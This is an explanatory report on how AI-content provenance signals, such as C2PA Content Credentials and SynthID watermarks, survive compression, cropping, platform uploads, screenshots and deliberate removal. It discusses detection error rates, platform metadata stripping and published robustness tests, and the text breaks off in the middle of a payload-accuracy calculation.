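# How well provenance signals survive ordinary processing and deliberate removal

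## What are provenance signals, and what counts as survival?

A provenance signal is a machine-readable mark or record that links a piece of digital content to its origin or its editing history. Companies that run AI image, audio, video and text generators (providers) add these signals so that people who later see the content can find out that an AI system made it, and sometimes which system and when. Camera makers use some of the same techniques to show that a photograph came from a camera. Since August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark their output in a machine-readable way, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies that sign it can comply.

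Most digital content changes after it is made. People crop it, compress it, photograph it off a screen and upload it again, and a few deliberately try to remove its provenance signals. How well a signal survives depends a great deal on where it is stored.

### Beside the content, inside it, or in the provider's records

Signed metadata is stored alongside the content, usually in the same file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and is known publicly as Content Credentials. The signed record, called a manifest, has three parts (C2PA, 2025): assertions, statements such as "created" or "edited"; a claim, which connects those statements to a signer; and a digital signature, which exposes tampering with any of it. Every manifest must include a hard binding, a cryptographic hash that ties it to the exact data of one file,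 so that even a small edit breaks the match. A valid signature shows who signed the record and that nobody has changed it since, but C2PA states explicitly that it does not show the statements are true. The European code asks for signed metadata without naming a standard, but IPTC (2026), the news industry's standards body, interprets the criteria as ones that only C2PA meets.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content itself. An encoder makes changes to the pixels or sound that are too small for people to notice, and a matching decoder looks for them. Some schemes add the pattern while the model is generating the content, and others add it afterwards, as Google DeepMind's SynthID does for images. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system had marked more than ten billion images and video frames. Its developers chose to add the watermark after generation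 largely because one detector can then serve all of Google's current and future generators. A watermark has room for little data. The version that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits (17 bytes) in an image of 512 by 512 pixels, whereas a manifest can hold a whole editing history. The bits that a watermark carries beyond its presence are called its payload, and often the most useful payload is an identifier that points to a fuller record elsewhere.

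Providers store fingerprints and logs separately from the file. To fingerprint an output, the provider computes a compact description of it (a "soft hash", designed to stay much the same after small changes), stores it, and compares later copies against the stored descriptions. Logging means keeping a record of the output itself. The European Commission suggests logging for text and fingerprinting for sound and pictures, but treats both as optional and not enough on their own to satisfy the law. Nobody can strip a fingerprint out of the file, but the database is a weak point. It costs money to keep, and Gowal and colleagues note that false matches become more common as it grows, so that a provider may have to keep entries for a limited time only.

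These methods can work together. The standard calls a watermark or fingerprint a "soft binding" when it is used to recover a manifest that has been separated from its content. The European code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark, but only a watermark for plain text, because a string of characters has nowhere to store metadata.

### One image on its way through the world

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a flooded street. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the resulting file carries a C2PA manifest and a SynthID watermark in the pixels.

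The user saves the picture to a phone. The saved file may be a byte-for-byte copy, or an app may have converted the picture to another format and recompressed it.

The user then opens the picture in an editing app, trims the edges, brightens the sky and adds a caption. The app decodes the file into pixels, changes them and encodes a new file. An app that supports C2PA can write a new manifest that lists the earlier picture as its "parent ingredient" and records the result of checking the old manifest. An app without that support leaves a gap in the history. The European code separates two sorts of edit. Brightening is an "in-place modification", which changes the pixel values but leaves each pixel where it was. Cropping is "desynchronisation", which shifts the remaining pixels to different coordinates and makes a pattern harder to detect if the decoder relies on its being in a particular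 position.

The user posts the result on a platform, a service that hosts and distributes uploads. Platforms commonly make resized and recompressed copies, and *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), notes that some social media sites drop metadata during upload. A second person then takes a screenshot. The phone saves what its display shows as a new file instead of copying the original, so the picture is saved at the display's resolution, perhaps with a row of buttons and a username around it. (Pointing a camera at the screen goes a step further, because the picture becomes light and then data again. Engineers call this route the analogue hole.) Finally, the second person posts the screenshot on another platform, which resizes and compresses it again.

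By the end, software has encoded the picture at least four times since it left the generator, and has also cropped, rescaled and drawn over it. Tests that apply one change to a fresh image resemble the first step or two of this process more than the last.

### Why a survival rate needs a false positive rate

Checking a hard binding gives a yes or a no. Watermark detection gives a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as "marked". That cut-off is the detection threshold. Two rates follow from it. The true positive rate is the share of marked items that the detector reports as marked, and the false positive rate is the share of unmarked items that it wrongly reports as marked. If $s$ is the detector's score, $\kappa$ the threshold and $\tau$ whatever has happened to the file on the way, then

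$$\mathrm{TPR}=P\big(s(\tau(x_{\text{marked}}))>\kappa\big),\qquad \mathrm{FPR}=P\big(s(x_{\text{unmarked}})>\kappa\big).$$

Lowering the detection threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. A detector that labels every image as watermarked has a true positive rate of 100% after any amount of cropping, but it is useless. So a claim that a watermark survives screenshots 95% of the time means very little without knowing how many unmarked screenshots would pass the same test. The 95% is unimpressive if one in ten would pass, but shows that the watermark is useful if only one in a thousand would.

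Gowal and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 0.1% when they compare image watermarks. At that rate, a platform that checked a million unmarked uploads would wrongly flag about a thousand of them. How much that matters depends on how many marked uploads there are to find. They distrust two common shortcuts. One is to report a single summary of performance across all thresholds, which mostly reflects thresholds that nobody would use. The other is to estimate very low false positive rates from a formula that assumes a decoder reading an unmarked image produces bits like fair coin flips. That assumption is generally false, so they count errors on real images instead.

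Test results also overstate how well a watermark survives when they rely on a separate detection threshold for each kind of damage. Researchers know which test images were JPEG-compressed and which were rotated, so they could pick the best threshold for each group. A deployed detector receives a file without its history, so it needs one threshold for everything. Gowal and colleagues hold each watermark to one threshold across 30 kinds of transformation, which shows how unevenly a watermark can perform. StegaStamp, an older academic watermark, scored 100% under added noise but about 25% under spatial changes such as rotation and cropping.

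Their procedure also has a weakness. The 0.1% false positive rate is an average across transformations, each at its harshest setting. In principle, one transformation out of 30 could have a rate of 3% and the other 29 a rate of zero, and the average would still be 0.1%. Anyone concerned with screenshots would therefore want the rate for screenshots alone.

A detector can also decline to answer. The method Gowal and colleagues favour compares a new image's score with the scores of $n$ images known to be unmarked. If $r$ of those score at least as high, the image gets the value $(1+r)/(n+1)$. Calling an image marked only when this value is 0.001 or less keeps the false positive rate at or below 0.1%, provided the reference images resemble those the detector will be used on. This requires at least 999 reference images. A corresponding test against images known to be marked limits the misses,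 and files that neither test settles get no verdict. Abstaining is honest, but readers then need the abstention rate as well as the two error rates, because a detector can have low error rates on the files it judges while abstaining on the difficult ones.

### Present, detectable, readable, read

People use "the signal survived" for at least four different situations.

A signal is present if some trace of it remains. It is detectable if a detector's score still clears the threshold or, for a manifest, if the record still validates. Its payload is readable if the bits can be decoded correctly. Finally, a person or a platform's software has to run the check and use the result. Each of these conditions can hold while the next one fails.

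A faint watermark may still be in the pixels but score just under the detection threshold. This case is easy to overlook because nobody observes it directly. Gowal and colleagues point out that a provider can improve its decoder at any time but cannot change the marks on images already in circulation, so an unchanged image that fails the check this year could pass next year. Detection also depends on who has access to the detector. Young and colleagues distinguish public watermarks from restricted ones, which selected partners can check, and private ones, which only a small group such as the provider's own staff can check. Nobody outside that group can detect a private watermark, however strong it is.

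The verification service described in OpenAI's developer documentation page *Content provenance* distinguishes several of these. It returns separate results for an image's manifest and watermark. The manifest can be trusted, valid, invalid or not present, and the service reports "detected" only when a trusted or valid manifest names OpenAI as its issuer and records an AI-generation step. An image with a sound manifest from another company is therefore reported as "not detected". The watermark result has fields for the model and the time of generation, but either can be empty even when the service has found the watermark. The documentation's sample reply shows a trusted manifest and an undetected watermark, so the two results can differ for the same file.

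Researchers usually measure how well a payload survives by bit accuracy, the share of individual bits that the decoder gets right. Guessing alone scores about 50%. Code accuracy, the share of images from which the entire payload comes out right, is less common and gives lower figures. It is the measure that matters for an account number or a pointer to a manifest, because one wrong digit leads to the wrong record or to none. In the hardest test that Gowal and colleagues ran, which used severe combinations of changes, the partner version of SynthID still detected 98.06% of marked images at the fixed false positive rate. Its bit accuracy was 89.46%, or about 14 wrong bits out of 136 per image on average. Detection therefore held up much better than the payload did, although the experiment didn't use error-correcting codes, which use some of the bits for redundancy and can repair part of the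 damage.

A watermark's payload can survive intact and still not give the viewer any provenance information. For a watermark that points to a manifest, the outcomes Young and colleagues list include a manifest missing from the registry and an unreachable checking service. The viewer's app may also have no checker, or the viewer may not have permission to use one. For now, the European code allows providers to limit text-watermark detectors to verified experts.

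### Accidents, removal and forgery

Ordinary processing is any change that people or software make without meaning to affect the signal. Removal is a deliberate attempt to make marked content test as unmarked. Forgery makes content carry a false signal of its origin, for instance by putting a provider's watermark on a picture that the provider's system did not produce.

A crop counts as deliberate removal if someone chose it to defeat the detector, and as ordinary processing otherwise. For ordinary processing, an average over typical changes is a fair measure of survival. For deliberate removal, the relevant figure is the worst case within the attacker's means, because an attacker will keep whichever change works. Gowal and colleagues distinguish attackers who can only submit files to a detector from attackers who hold the full model, and the same watermark may withstand the first kind but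 fail against the second. A removal result is therefore hard to interpret unless it states the attacker's level of access, just as a survival rate is hard to interpret without a false positive rate.

Two products can both be called "robust" after passing quite different tests, because sources define the word differently. Gowal and colleagues use it only for resistance to everyday changes and put attacks under "security". Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images*, include resistance to deliberate removal in robustness and use "security" mainly for forgery and misuse. The European code's robustness requirement covers both common alterations and attacks.

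The usual error rates also don't cover forgery, because they measure only accidental errors. A false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary unmarked pictures doesn't measure how often the detector would err on pictures made to fool it.

### Provenance signals are not AI detectors

Provenance checks differ from AI-content classifiers, though much public discussion conflates them. A classifier examines unmarked content and estimates from its features whether a machine made it, which the European code calls forensic detection. It relies on traits that synthetic content happens to have, and those traits shift whenever a new generator appears. A watermark decoder instead looks for a pattern that a known party planted. Both can be statistical and both make mistakes, but a detected watermark points to a particular provider, while a positive classifier result indicates that the content is probably synthetic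 and usually doesn't identify the source.

Negative results also differ. A classifier that returns "not AI" has assessed the content itself, possibly wrongly, while a provenance check that finds no signal leaves open whether AI made the content. OpenAI warns that its own images can lose their metadata or watermark, that older ones may never have had them, and that its checking service does not look for other companies' output.

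Young and colleagues speculatively put the accuracy of Microsoft's in-house classifiers at around 95% on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. If the classifiers err equally often on real and synthetic media, their false positive rate is 5%, fifty times the 0.1% rate at which Gowal and colleagues compare watermarks. The European Commission judged classifiers too immature to meet the AI Act's quality requirements and made them optional. But unlike provenance signals, classifiers need no cooperation from whoever made the content, so they may be the only automated check available for output from an openly downloadable model whose operator never added a mark.

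## Do Content Credentials and other metadata survive editing, uploads and screenshots?

Content Credentials survive copying and usually survive editing in software that supports them. Screenshots don't preserve them, most other processing removes or invalidates them, and large platforms have often failed to keep them. This is partly because a manifest matches the exact bytes of only one file, and partly because of how platforms handle uploads.

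### How software builds and checks a manifest

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, gives the example of a photograph from a camera that supports the standard. The camera first writes its assertions, which in this example include details of the camera, a thumbnail and a cryptographic hash of the picture. A hash is a short number computed from data, and changing even one bit of the data gives a completely different number. C2PA defines 20 standard kinds of assertion, and every manifest needs at least two, the hard binding and a list of actions.

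The camera then hashes each assertion, lists those hashes in the claim and signs the claim with a private key. If $H$ is the hash function, $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the assertions and $k$ is the key, the claim $C$ and the signature $\sigma$ are roughly

$$C=\big(H(A_1),\dots,H(A_n),\ \text{signing tool},\ \text{file ID}\big),\qquad \sigma=\mathrm{Sign}_k(C).$$

Altering a recorded action changes the hash of the assertion that contains it, so the hash no longer matches the one in the claim. Changing the claim to match invalidates the signature, and only someone with the signing key can produce a new signature in the same name.

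The manifest usually sits inside the file it describes, so adding a hash of the whole file to the manifest would change the file and make the hash wrong. The software therefore reserves a padded block, embeds a provisional manifest there, hashes everything outside the block, and then fills in the real hash and signature without changing the block's length. The hard binding is the hash $d=H(x_{\setminus E})$, where $x$ is the file and $E$ is the part left out. C2PA recommends leaving out only one range where possible, because data inside an excluded range can change without failing the hash check.

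The camera can also ask an outside authority for a time-stamp, which proves that the signature existed at a certain moment. Without a time-stamp, a manifest stops being valid when its signing certificate expires, even if nobody has changed the file. Software can add the time-stamp later, but only while the certificate is still valid.

A validator is a program that checks a manifest. Under C2PA's specification, it checks the signature, whether the signer's certificate leads back to an issuer on a trust list, and whether that certificate was in force at the time of signing. It also recomputes the hash of every assertion, compares it with the claim, and recomputes $d$ from the file. In C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a result of "valid" means the record and the content are both intact, and "trusted" means the signer is also on C2PA's trust list.

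### Recompression, crops and screenshots

A byte-for-byte copy of a file still matches its hard binding, the hash stored in its manifest, but a recompressed copy does not, even if it looks the same. If the program that recompressed the file saved only the pixels, a validator finds no manifest. If the program also copied the old metadata, the validator finds a manifest that fails the hash check.

An editor that supports the standard avoids both outcomes by signing a new manifest, which lists the crop among its actions. The camera's manifest normally stays in the file as the record of the parent ingredient. If the camera's manifest includes a thumbnail, viewers may be able to see what the crop cut off.

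But viewers now have to trust the editing program for the older part of the picture's history. A validator checks only the newest manifest's hard binding, since the data that the camera hashed is no longer there. It can still confirm the camera's signature, but it has to rely on the validation result that the editing program recorded to establish that the camera's manifest belonged to the camera's picture. Each further edit adds another program to trust.

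Software that supports Content Credentials is also still fairly scarce. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed the conformance programme that C2PA opened in June 2025. Other products implement the standard without going through the programme. C2PA advises buyers to ask vendors to demonstrate their products on the buyer's own workflow.

Cropping a file in an editor that doesn't support Content Credentials has the same two possible outcomes as recompression. An editor that does support them can later sign a new manifest for the cropped file, but if the old manifest is gone, the new history starts with a file of unknown provenance.

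An edit that changes no pixels can still invalidate a manifest. C2PA recommends that signers include ordinary metadata, such as captions and camera settings, in the hash where possible, to protect it from tampering. Correcting a caption's spelling in a program that doesn't support C2PA then invalidates the whole manifest. If the signer leaves those fields out of the hash, the manifest survives the correction, but the validator reports that the hash doesn't cover the whole file.

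A screenshot captures the pixels on the display but not the metadata, so the new file has no manifest. C2PA advises users to avoid screenshots and always work from the original exported file. Only a soft binding can link the screenshot back to the manifest, and only if someone has kept a copy of the manifest.

### Missing manifests and failed ones

According to the guidance, the result "No Content Credentials found" means either that no conformant tool created the file or that something later stripped the credentials. The validator cannot determine which happened.

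A manifest that is present but fails validation is more informative than a missing one, because the validator returns different codes for an expired certificate, an unknown signer and a hash mismatch. But even a hash mismatch doesn't show that anyone tampered with the picture. According to C2PA's specification, either the file has changed or the software has found the wrong manifest. If the file has changed, the mismatch doesn't show how much, since a routine re-encode and a swapped face fail in the same way.

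A file can also contain only a link to a manifest on a server. The validator reports the manifest as inaccessible while the server is unreachable.

Most viewers will never see the difference between a broken manifest and a missing one. C2PA says that software should not display information from an invalid manifest, and that if it does, it must warn people not to attribute the information to the signer. An app that follows the first recommendation may show the same blank space in both cases. To help credentials survive, a platform that deletes manifests has to stop deleting them, while one that breaks them has to sign new ones.

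### Why platforms drop metadata

Platforms were removing metadata long before AI images were common. IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* describes the third round of a test that began in 2013. IPTC members uploaded a photograph with known values in many metadata fields to about a dozen sites. Some of the loss looked accidental. IPTC's *Many social media sites still remove image rights information from photos* reports that some downloaded pictures kept their metadata if their size was unchanged but lost it if the site had rescaled them. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, suggested that the sites' quality-assurance staff might not know about the loss.

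Transcoding, which means decoding a file and encoding it again in another form, is the main technical obstacle for Content Credentials. If a platform copied the manifest into every resized version of an upload, the copies would be invalid. To keep the credentials valid, the platform has to sign a new manifest for each version and declare the resizing in it. Creating a manifest takes computation and sometimes a request to an online service, so C2PA's implementation guidance recommends doing it as rarely as possible. Publishers have the same problem on their own websites. IPTC (2026) tells them to sign every image size their content management system generates and to configure their delivery networks not to strip metadata.

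Manifests also take up space. C2PA's specification recommends an initial 25 kilobytes of padding for the signature alone, and thumbnails and earlier manifests add more. The padding adds little to the size of a video but would double the size of a 25-kilobyte preview image. The specification lists a manifest larger than its content as one reason to store the manifest separately.

Privacy is another reason to remove metadata. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out that products using the standard can record the precise location where someone made a picture and details about its creator, and that not all creators want to identify themselves. Removing all the metadata protects them, though crudely. News organisations have a similar concern about their sources. C2PA allows selective redaction, but few tools implement it well, so IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping",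 in which the publisher strips all the C2PA metadata from a picture and then signs a new manifest containing only what it is willing to vouch for. IPTC describes the metadata as removable by design, and argues that forcing it to persist might harm compatibility and users' control over their files.

A platform can also use credentials and then discard them. Its software reads the manifest when the file arrives, stores the result in the platform's database, makes resized versions without the manifest and displays a label beside them. According to IPTC, TikTok automatically labels uploads whose manifests identify them as AI-generated, and LinkedIn puts a "cr" pin on images with valid credentials. But the image LinkedIn serves has no manifest, so users can't check its credentials with an independent validator and have to trust LinkedIn's result. If someone saves the image and posts it elsewhere,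 the new post has neither the manifest nor the pin.

### One Sora video on eight platforms

The clearest test of whether large platforms keep Content Credentials is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2025, Post reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that its Content Credentials named OpenAI as the issuer and generative AI as the method. They posted it to Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube with the default settings for new posts.

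None of the eight platforms kept the credentials on the video or gave users another way to see them. Only YouTube disclosed anything. It called the clip "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI, in a description that viewers had to click to open.

The experiment tested one video once, but a platform's software probably treats most similar uploads alike, and these eight services account for a large share of social media. The result may not extend to still images, because Meta and Pinterest had promised to use the standard to label AI images but had said nothing about video. The test also doesn't show at which step each platform lost the manifest, or whether any of them read it first. YouTube's label suggests that it might have read the manifest, but the Post does not report what triggered the label.

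TikTok and LinkedIn had both said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video, but neither labelled the test video. In July 2026, IPTC described both companies as reading credentials, so their systems may have improved since the test, or they may work for only some files. There is less sign of change in whether platforms keep credentials, since IPTC still found LinkedIn serving images without their manifests. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-founded group that promotes the technology, also acknowledges in *The three pillars of provenance that make up durable Content Credentials* that platforms commonly remove metadata.

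### Credentials on news sites

IPTC also counts how many images on publishers' websites have a manifest. Its crawler, Metawatch, found manifests in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) on 1 July 2026, according to its results page, *C2PA content credentials*. Four of those 15 images came from IPTC's own website. Earlier crawls found four manifests on 19 May, five on 3 June and 15 on 15 June.

The share of images with a manifest, 0.22%, is the share that ever had one, $a$, multiplied by the fraction of those that kept it, $r$. The result fits equally well if hardly any images had credentials and publishers kept them all ($a=0.22\%$, $r=100\%$), or if 22% had credentials and publishers kept 1% of them ($a=22\%$, $r=1\%$). The count therefore cannot show that publishers strip 99.8% of credentials. Measuring $r$ requires files known to have had a manifest at the start, as in the Post's test.

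The value of $a$ is probably low. In *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025), PetaPixel reported that a browser extension that displays credentials was mostly useless over two weeks of use, and blamed the disjointed adoption of the standard by camera makers and software companies. Adoption has grown since then, but most pictures in a news archive are older than the tools that could have signed them.

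Of the 15 manifests, 13 were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one no longer matched its image, which IPTC says typically happens when a delivery network re-encodes a file. If publishers' systems often re-encoded pictures while keeping the old manifests, the crawler would have found many mismatches rather than one. This suggests that systems which damage credentials usually remove them altogether, though with so few cases it is only a hint. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than any other issuer, so some AI-generated images do reach news sites with their credentials in place.

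### Unsigned labels such as Digital Source Type

Some providers use a simple metadata field instead of a manifest. The field, IPTC's Digital Source Type, records how an image was made, for example by a generative model. Meta AI writes it in XMP, a common format for photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google's Gemini put the same information inside a signed manifest.

The unsigned version is less fragile in one respect because it has no hash to break. A program can crop or recompress the picture, copy the XMP across and leave the label as readable as before. However, anybody with a metadata editor can change or delete the label, and no check will reveal the change. A platform that removes all metadata will also remove the label.

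Platforms may also not check the metadata field. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, which discusses a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator, reports that Instagram recognised some of Meta AI's images as AI-generated but that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. IPTC concludes that those three do not check the field, but they might instead strip the XMP before their checks run, which would have the same result for viewers.

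### What a missing credential means

A picture file without credentials doesn't show why they are missing. Its maker may have used an older camera or an unsupported app, or chosen not to add them. The version of Sora that OpenAI offered to software developers added none, according to the Post. Ordinary processing, a publisher protecting a source, or someone trying to deceive people may also have removed the credentials.

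When a platform removes most manifests, a missing one is little evidence of whether AI made a picture. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half the pictures in a collection are AI-generated and half are photographs, that 80% of the AI pictures and 5% of the photographs started with a manifest, and that the platform keeps 2% of manifests. After upload, 98.4% of the AI pictures and 99.9% of the photographs will have no manifest. Learning that a picture has none lowers the chance that AI made it from 50% to 49.6%.

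If the platform kept every manifest, finding no credentials would lower the chance that the picture is AI-generated to about 17%, because in this example AI companies sign a far larger share of their output than photographers do. If photographers signed the larger share, missing credentials would raise that chance instead. The calculation assumes that nobody deliberately picks a generator that leaves its images unsigned, but someone trying to deceive people would.

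Official advice conflicts on how to treat media without Content Credentials. C2PA advises people to be cautious about content with missing or invalid credentials, and IPTC hopes that the absence of C2PA metadata will one day be enough to indicate that content might not be trustworthy. But in the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), the US agency and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts say that a lack of provenance information should not automatically make media less trustworthy, since people may omit it for privacy or commercial reasons or because of technical limits. They also say the public may become suspicious of unsigned media if the technology spreads widely.

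The agencies have the better case for now. By Metawatch's figures, a rule that treated missing credentials as suspicious would flag more than 99% of the images on the news sites that IPTC crawled. The rule makes more sense for a single source that is known to sign its files. France Télévisions, for example, signs its daily news broadcasts, so an unsigned file that supposedly came straight from the broadcaster is worth checking. If the same clip appears on a platform that strips metadata, the missing signature is not a reason to check it.

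## Do watermarks in images, audio and video survive ordinary processing?

In Google's own tests, its SynthID watermark almost always survives everyday image edits. Other published image watermarks do much worse, especially when several edits are combined. In all of them, the payload (the data the watermark carries) is easier to destroy than the evidence that a watermark is there. AI editing is a separate problem because it redraws a picture instead of adjusting it. Researchers have studied watermarks in audio and video less than those in still images.

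### How developers train an encoder and a decoder

Most recent watermarking systems consist of two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder, that developers train together. The encoder makes small changes to a copy of an image. A simulator then crops, blurs or compresses the copy, and the decoder classifies the result as marked or unmarked. The decoder also receives damaged images that never had a watermark, so it can't succeed by labelling every image as marked. The training program adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes. After many rounds, the encoder produces patterns that survive the simulated damage, and the decoder recognises them.

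Gowal and colleagues write the goal as

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\big[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon .$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $g$ the decoder, $x$ an image and $\tau$ a randomly chosen kind of damage. The decoder answers $+1$ for marked and $-1$ for unmarked, and the penalty $\ell$ is high when the answer is wrong. The last part limits the visible difference $d$ between the original and the marked copy to a small $\epsilon$. To make the watermark carry a payload, the developers also give the encoder a random string of bits and penalise the decoder for each bit it misreads.

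The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over images and kinds of damage. Training therefore produces a watermark that does well on average against the simulated damage, but it guarantees little else. According to Gowal and colleagues, earlier work often overlooked simple changes. Among well-known schemes, Gaussian Shading was tested without rotations or flips, and Stable Signature without several types of noise. Severe tests can also mislead, because a neural network may perform worse on a slight rotation than on a quarter turn.

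### Why a stronger watermark is more visible or holds less

A simplified model shows why robustness, image quality and payload size compete. Suppose the encoder makes each of $n$ pixels lighter or darker by an amount $a$, following a secret pattern, and later processing adds random noise of typical size $\sigma$ to each pixel. A detector that knows the pattern can add up the evidence from all the pixels, and the watermark then stands out from the noise by $a\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ standard deviations. If the pixels are divided among $C$ payload bits, each bit has only $n/C$ pixels and stands out by

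$$z=\frac{a}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n}{C}} .$$

If a watermark as a whole stands out by 20 standard deviations and carries 16 bits, each bit stands out by 5, and the decoder misreads about one bit in 3.5 million. With 136 bits, each stands out by only 1.7, and the decoder misreads about 4% of them. Halving $a$ to make the watermark less visible raises that error rate to about 20%. Cropping away three quarters of the picture has the same effect, even if the decoder is given the exact position of the remaining quarter. But in both cases the whole pattern still stands out by 10 standard deviations, so a detector that is given the expected bits would find it easily.

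Trained encoders are more sophisticated than this, but their developers face the same choice. Visibility is the hardest part to measure. While developing SynthID, Gowal and colleagues compared original and marked images side by side and tried to pick out the marked one, aiming for a success rate between 40% and 60%, which is close to guessing. They also collected 10,000 ratings per watermark from outside raters, who saw one image at a time and looked for flaws. SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, added the fewest visible flaws of the eight watermarks tested. StegaStamp added the most, so its excellent resistance to noise comes with lower image quality. Automatic quality scores missed some obvious flaws, particularly small ones.

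A busy photograph hides a faint pattern better than a logo, a smooth gradient or a piece of pixel art. Gowal and colleagues point out that a provider can improve the trade-off by leaving difficult content, such as nearly uniform images, unmarked. A survival rate measured only on marked images excludes these, so the share of the provider's total output that remains detectable could be lower.

### Watermarks placed during generation

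An encoder that works on finished images has to alter them and adds some computing time to each one. The alternative is to add the watermark while the model generates the image, so an unmarked version never exists.

*Luminark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. The provider divides the image into a grid of square patches and secretly chooses a brightness threshold for each patch and whether the patch should be above or below it. Many image generators build a picture in steps, and at each step Luminark nudges any patch on the wrong side of its threshold towards the correct side. The detector measures the average brightness of each patch and counts how many match the secret pattern.

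In an unmarked picture, each patch has an even chance of matching the provider's random pattern, so the number of matches behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. With 64 patches, 45 matches (70%) are enough to call an image marked at a false positive rate of 0.1%. With 1,024 patches, 562 matches (55%) are enough. The coin-toss assumption, which is generally wrong for trained decoders, holds here because the provider chooses the pattern at random. But the provider then uses the same pattern for every picture. Skies are usually bright and at the top, so an unlucky pattern could match far more photographs than the coin-toss calculation predicts, and providers would still need to count false positives on real images.

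Noise and mild compression hardly change the average brightness of a patch. Cropping is harder because the remaining content no longer lines up with the grid, so the detector must first work out the original alignment. Xu and colleagues report high detection rates after common transformations across nine generative models.

Other schemes hide a pattern in the random noise that a diffusion model starts from. To check an image, the detector must run the generation process backwards to recover that noise, which takes a lot of computation. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, for example on everything uploaded to a platform, so slow detection is a serious drawback. They also note that these schemes depend on the design of a particular model, and that even those that don't reduce image quality can make a model's outputs less varied.

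Watermarks added to finished images can survive geometric changes. Google adds SynthID this way, and SynthID-O was detected in 99.97% of marked images after the harshest geometric changes in Google's test. This is strong evidence against treating it as a general rule that such watermarks are vulnerable to geometric changes because they are not part of how the image is made, as Cao and colleagues argue. They describe SynthID as an in-generation system, which doesn't match how Google applies it.

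### How eight watermarks did in Google's test

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O and seven published watermarks on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. They chose 30 changes that anyone could make with a phone or social media app, or that software might make automatically, and grouped them into colour, noise, overlays, image quality, spatial changes and combinations. In one round they set the strength of each change at random, within a range that kept the picture's content intact and its quality reasonable. In the other they used the harshest value, usually one end of that range. The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and bit accuracy, for which random guessing would give about 50%.

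| Watermark | Payload (bits) | Detected, all changes, random strength | Detected, harshest combinations | Bit accuracy, all changes, random strength | Bit accuracy, harshest combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | 136 | 99.98% | 98% | 99.59% | 89% |
| WAM | 32 | 91% | 56% | 91% | 72% |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 256 | 89% | 31% | 90% | 60% |
| TrustMark-Q | 100 | 79% | 21% | 87% | 58% |
| VideoSeal 0.0 | 96 | 79% | 28% | 83% | 59% |
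| StegaStamp | 100 | 72% | 27% | 85% | 63% |
| InvisMark | 100 | 70% | 7% | 79% | 53% |
| TrustMark-P | 100 | 66% | 4% | 79% | 52% |

When processing was applied at random strengths, the detector missed the SynthID-O watermark in about one marked image in 5,000. Under the harshest combinations of processing, it missed about one in 50, while WAM, the best of the other watermarks, went undetected in nearly half of the images.

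How well a watermark survives depends heavily on the kind of edit. After text or a logo was added, all eight watermarks were still detected at least 98% of the time, even at the harshest setting. Spatial changes such as rotation did much more damage. At the harshest setting, detection fell to 76% for WAM, 52% for VideoSeal 1.0 and 15% for StegaStamp. Widely shared images may have been trimmed, resized and reposted, so the results for combined edits are probably the most relevant to them.

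Detection also depends on image size. In the main test, Gowal and colleagues resized every photograph to 512 by 512 pixels. When they kept the original sizes, which average 469 by 387, SynthID-O's detection rate across all changes at their harshest fell from 99.72% to somewhere above 97%. Thumbnails and previews are smaller still, so they may lose the watermark more often.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Google tested its own product. Its researchers chose the 30 changes and their strengths, and they also trained SynthID against a wide range of simulated damage, which probably included many of the same changes. The other watermarks ran with their default settings and had been trained on other mixtures of damage, and one of them, VideoSeal, was designed mainly for video. The design of the test may therefore explain part of SynthID-O's lead, although its low miss rate is harder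 to explain that way. Google used only photographs, so the results don't cover logos and drawings, on which Gowal and colleagues say a watermark may be more fragile. It also tested the partner version, not the one in its own products.

Independent tests matter more as more content depends on SynthID. Google had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content by May 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. A year later the total was over 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio. By October 2026 the number of images and videos had reached 180 billion, according to gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026), which implies about 17 billion new items a month since May.

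Other companies have also adopted SynthID. OpenAI began adding it to images in May 2026 and to supported audio in July, as a backup for when metadata is lost. Google opened its SynthID detector to the public in October. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the detector covered four companies' watermarks, and *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) reported that Apple's models would follow soon. A kind of damage that makes SynthID undetectable could now affect several companies' content at once.

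### Why a detectable watermark may not be traceable

A bit accuracy of 99% sounds almost perfect, but one wrong bit is enough to turn an account number into someone else's. If each of $C$ bits is read correctly with probability $p$, and errors are independent of one another, the decoder recovers the whole payload with probability $p^C$. For an assumed payload of 64 bits without error correction,

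$$0.99^{64}\approx 0.53 .$$

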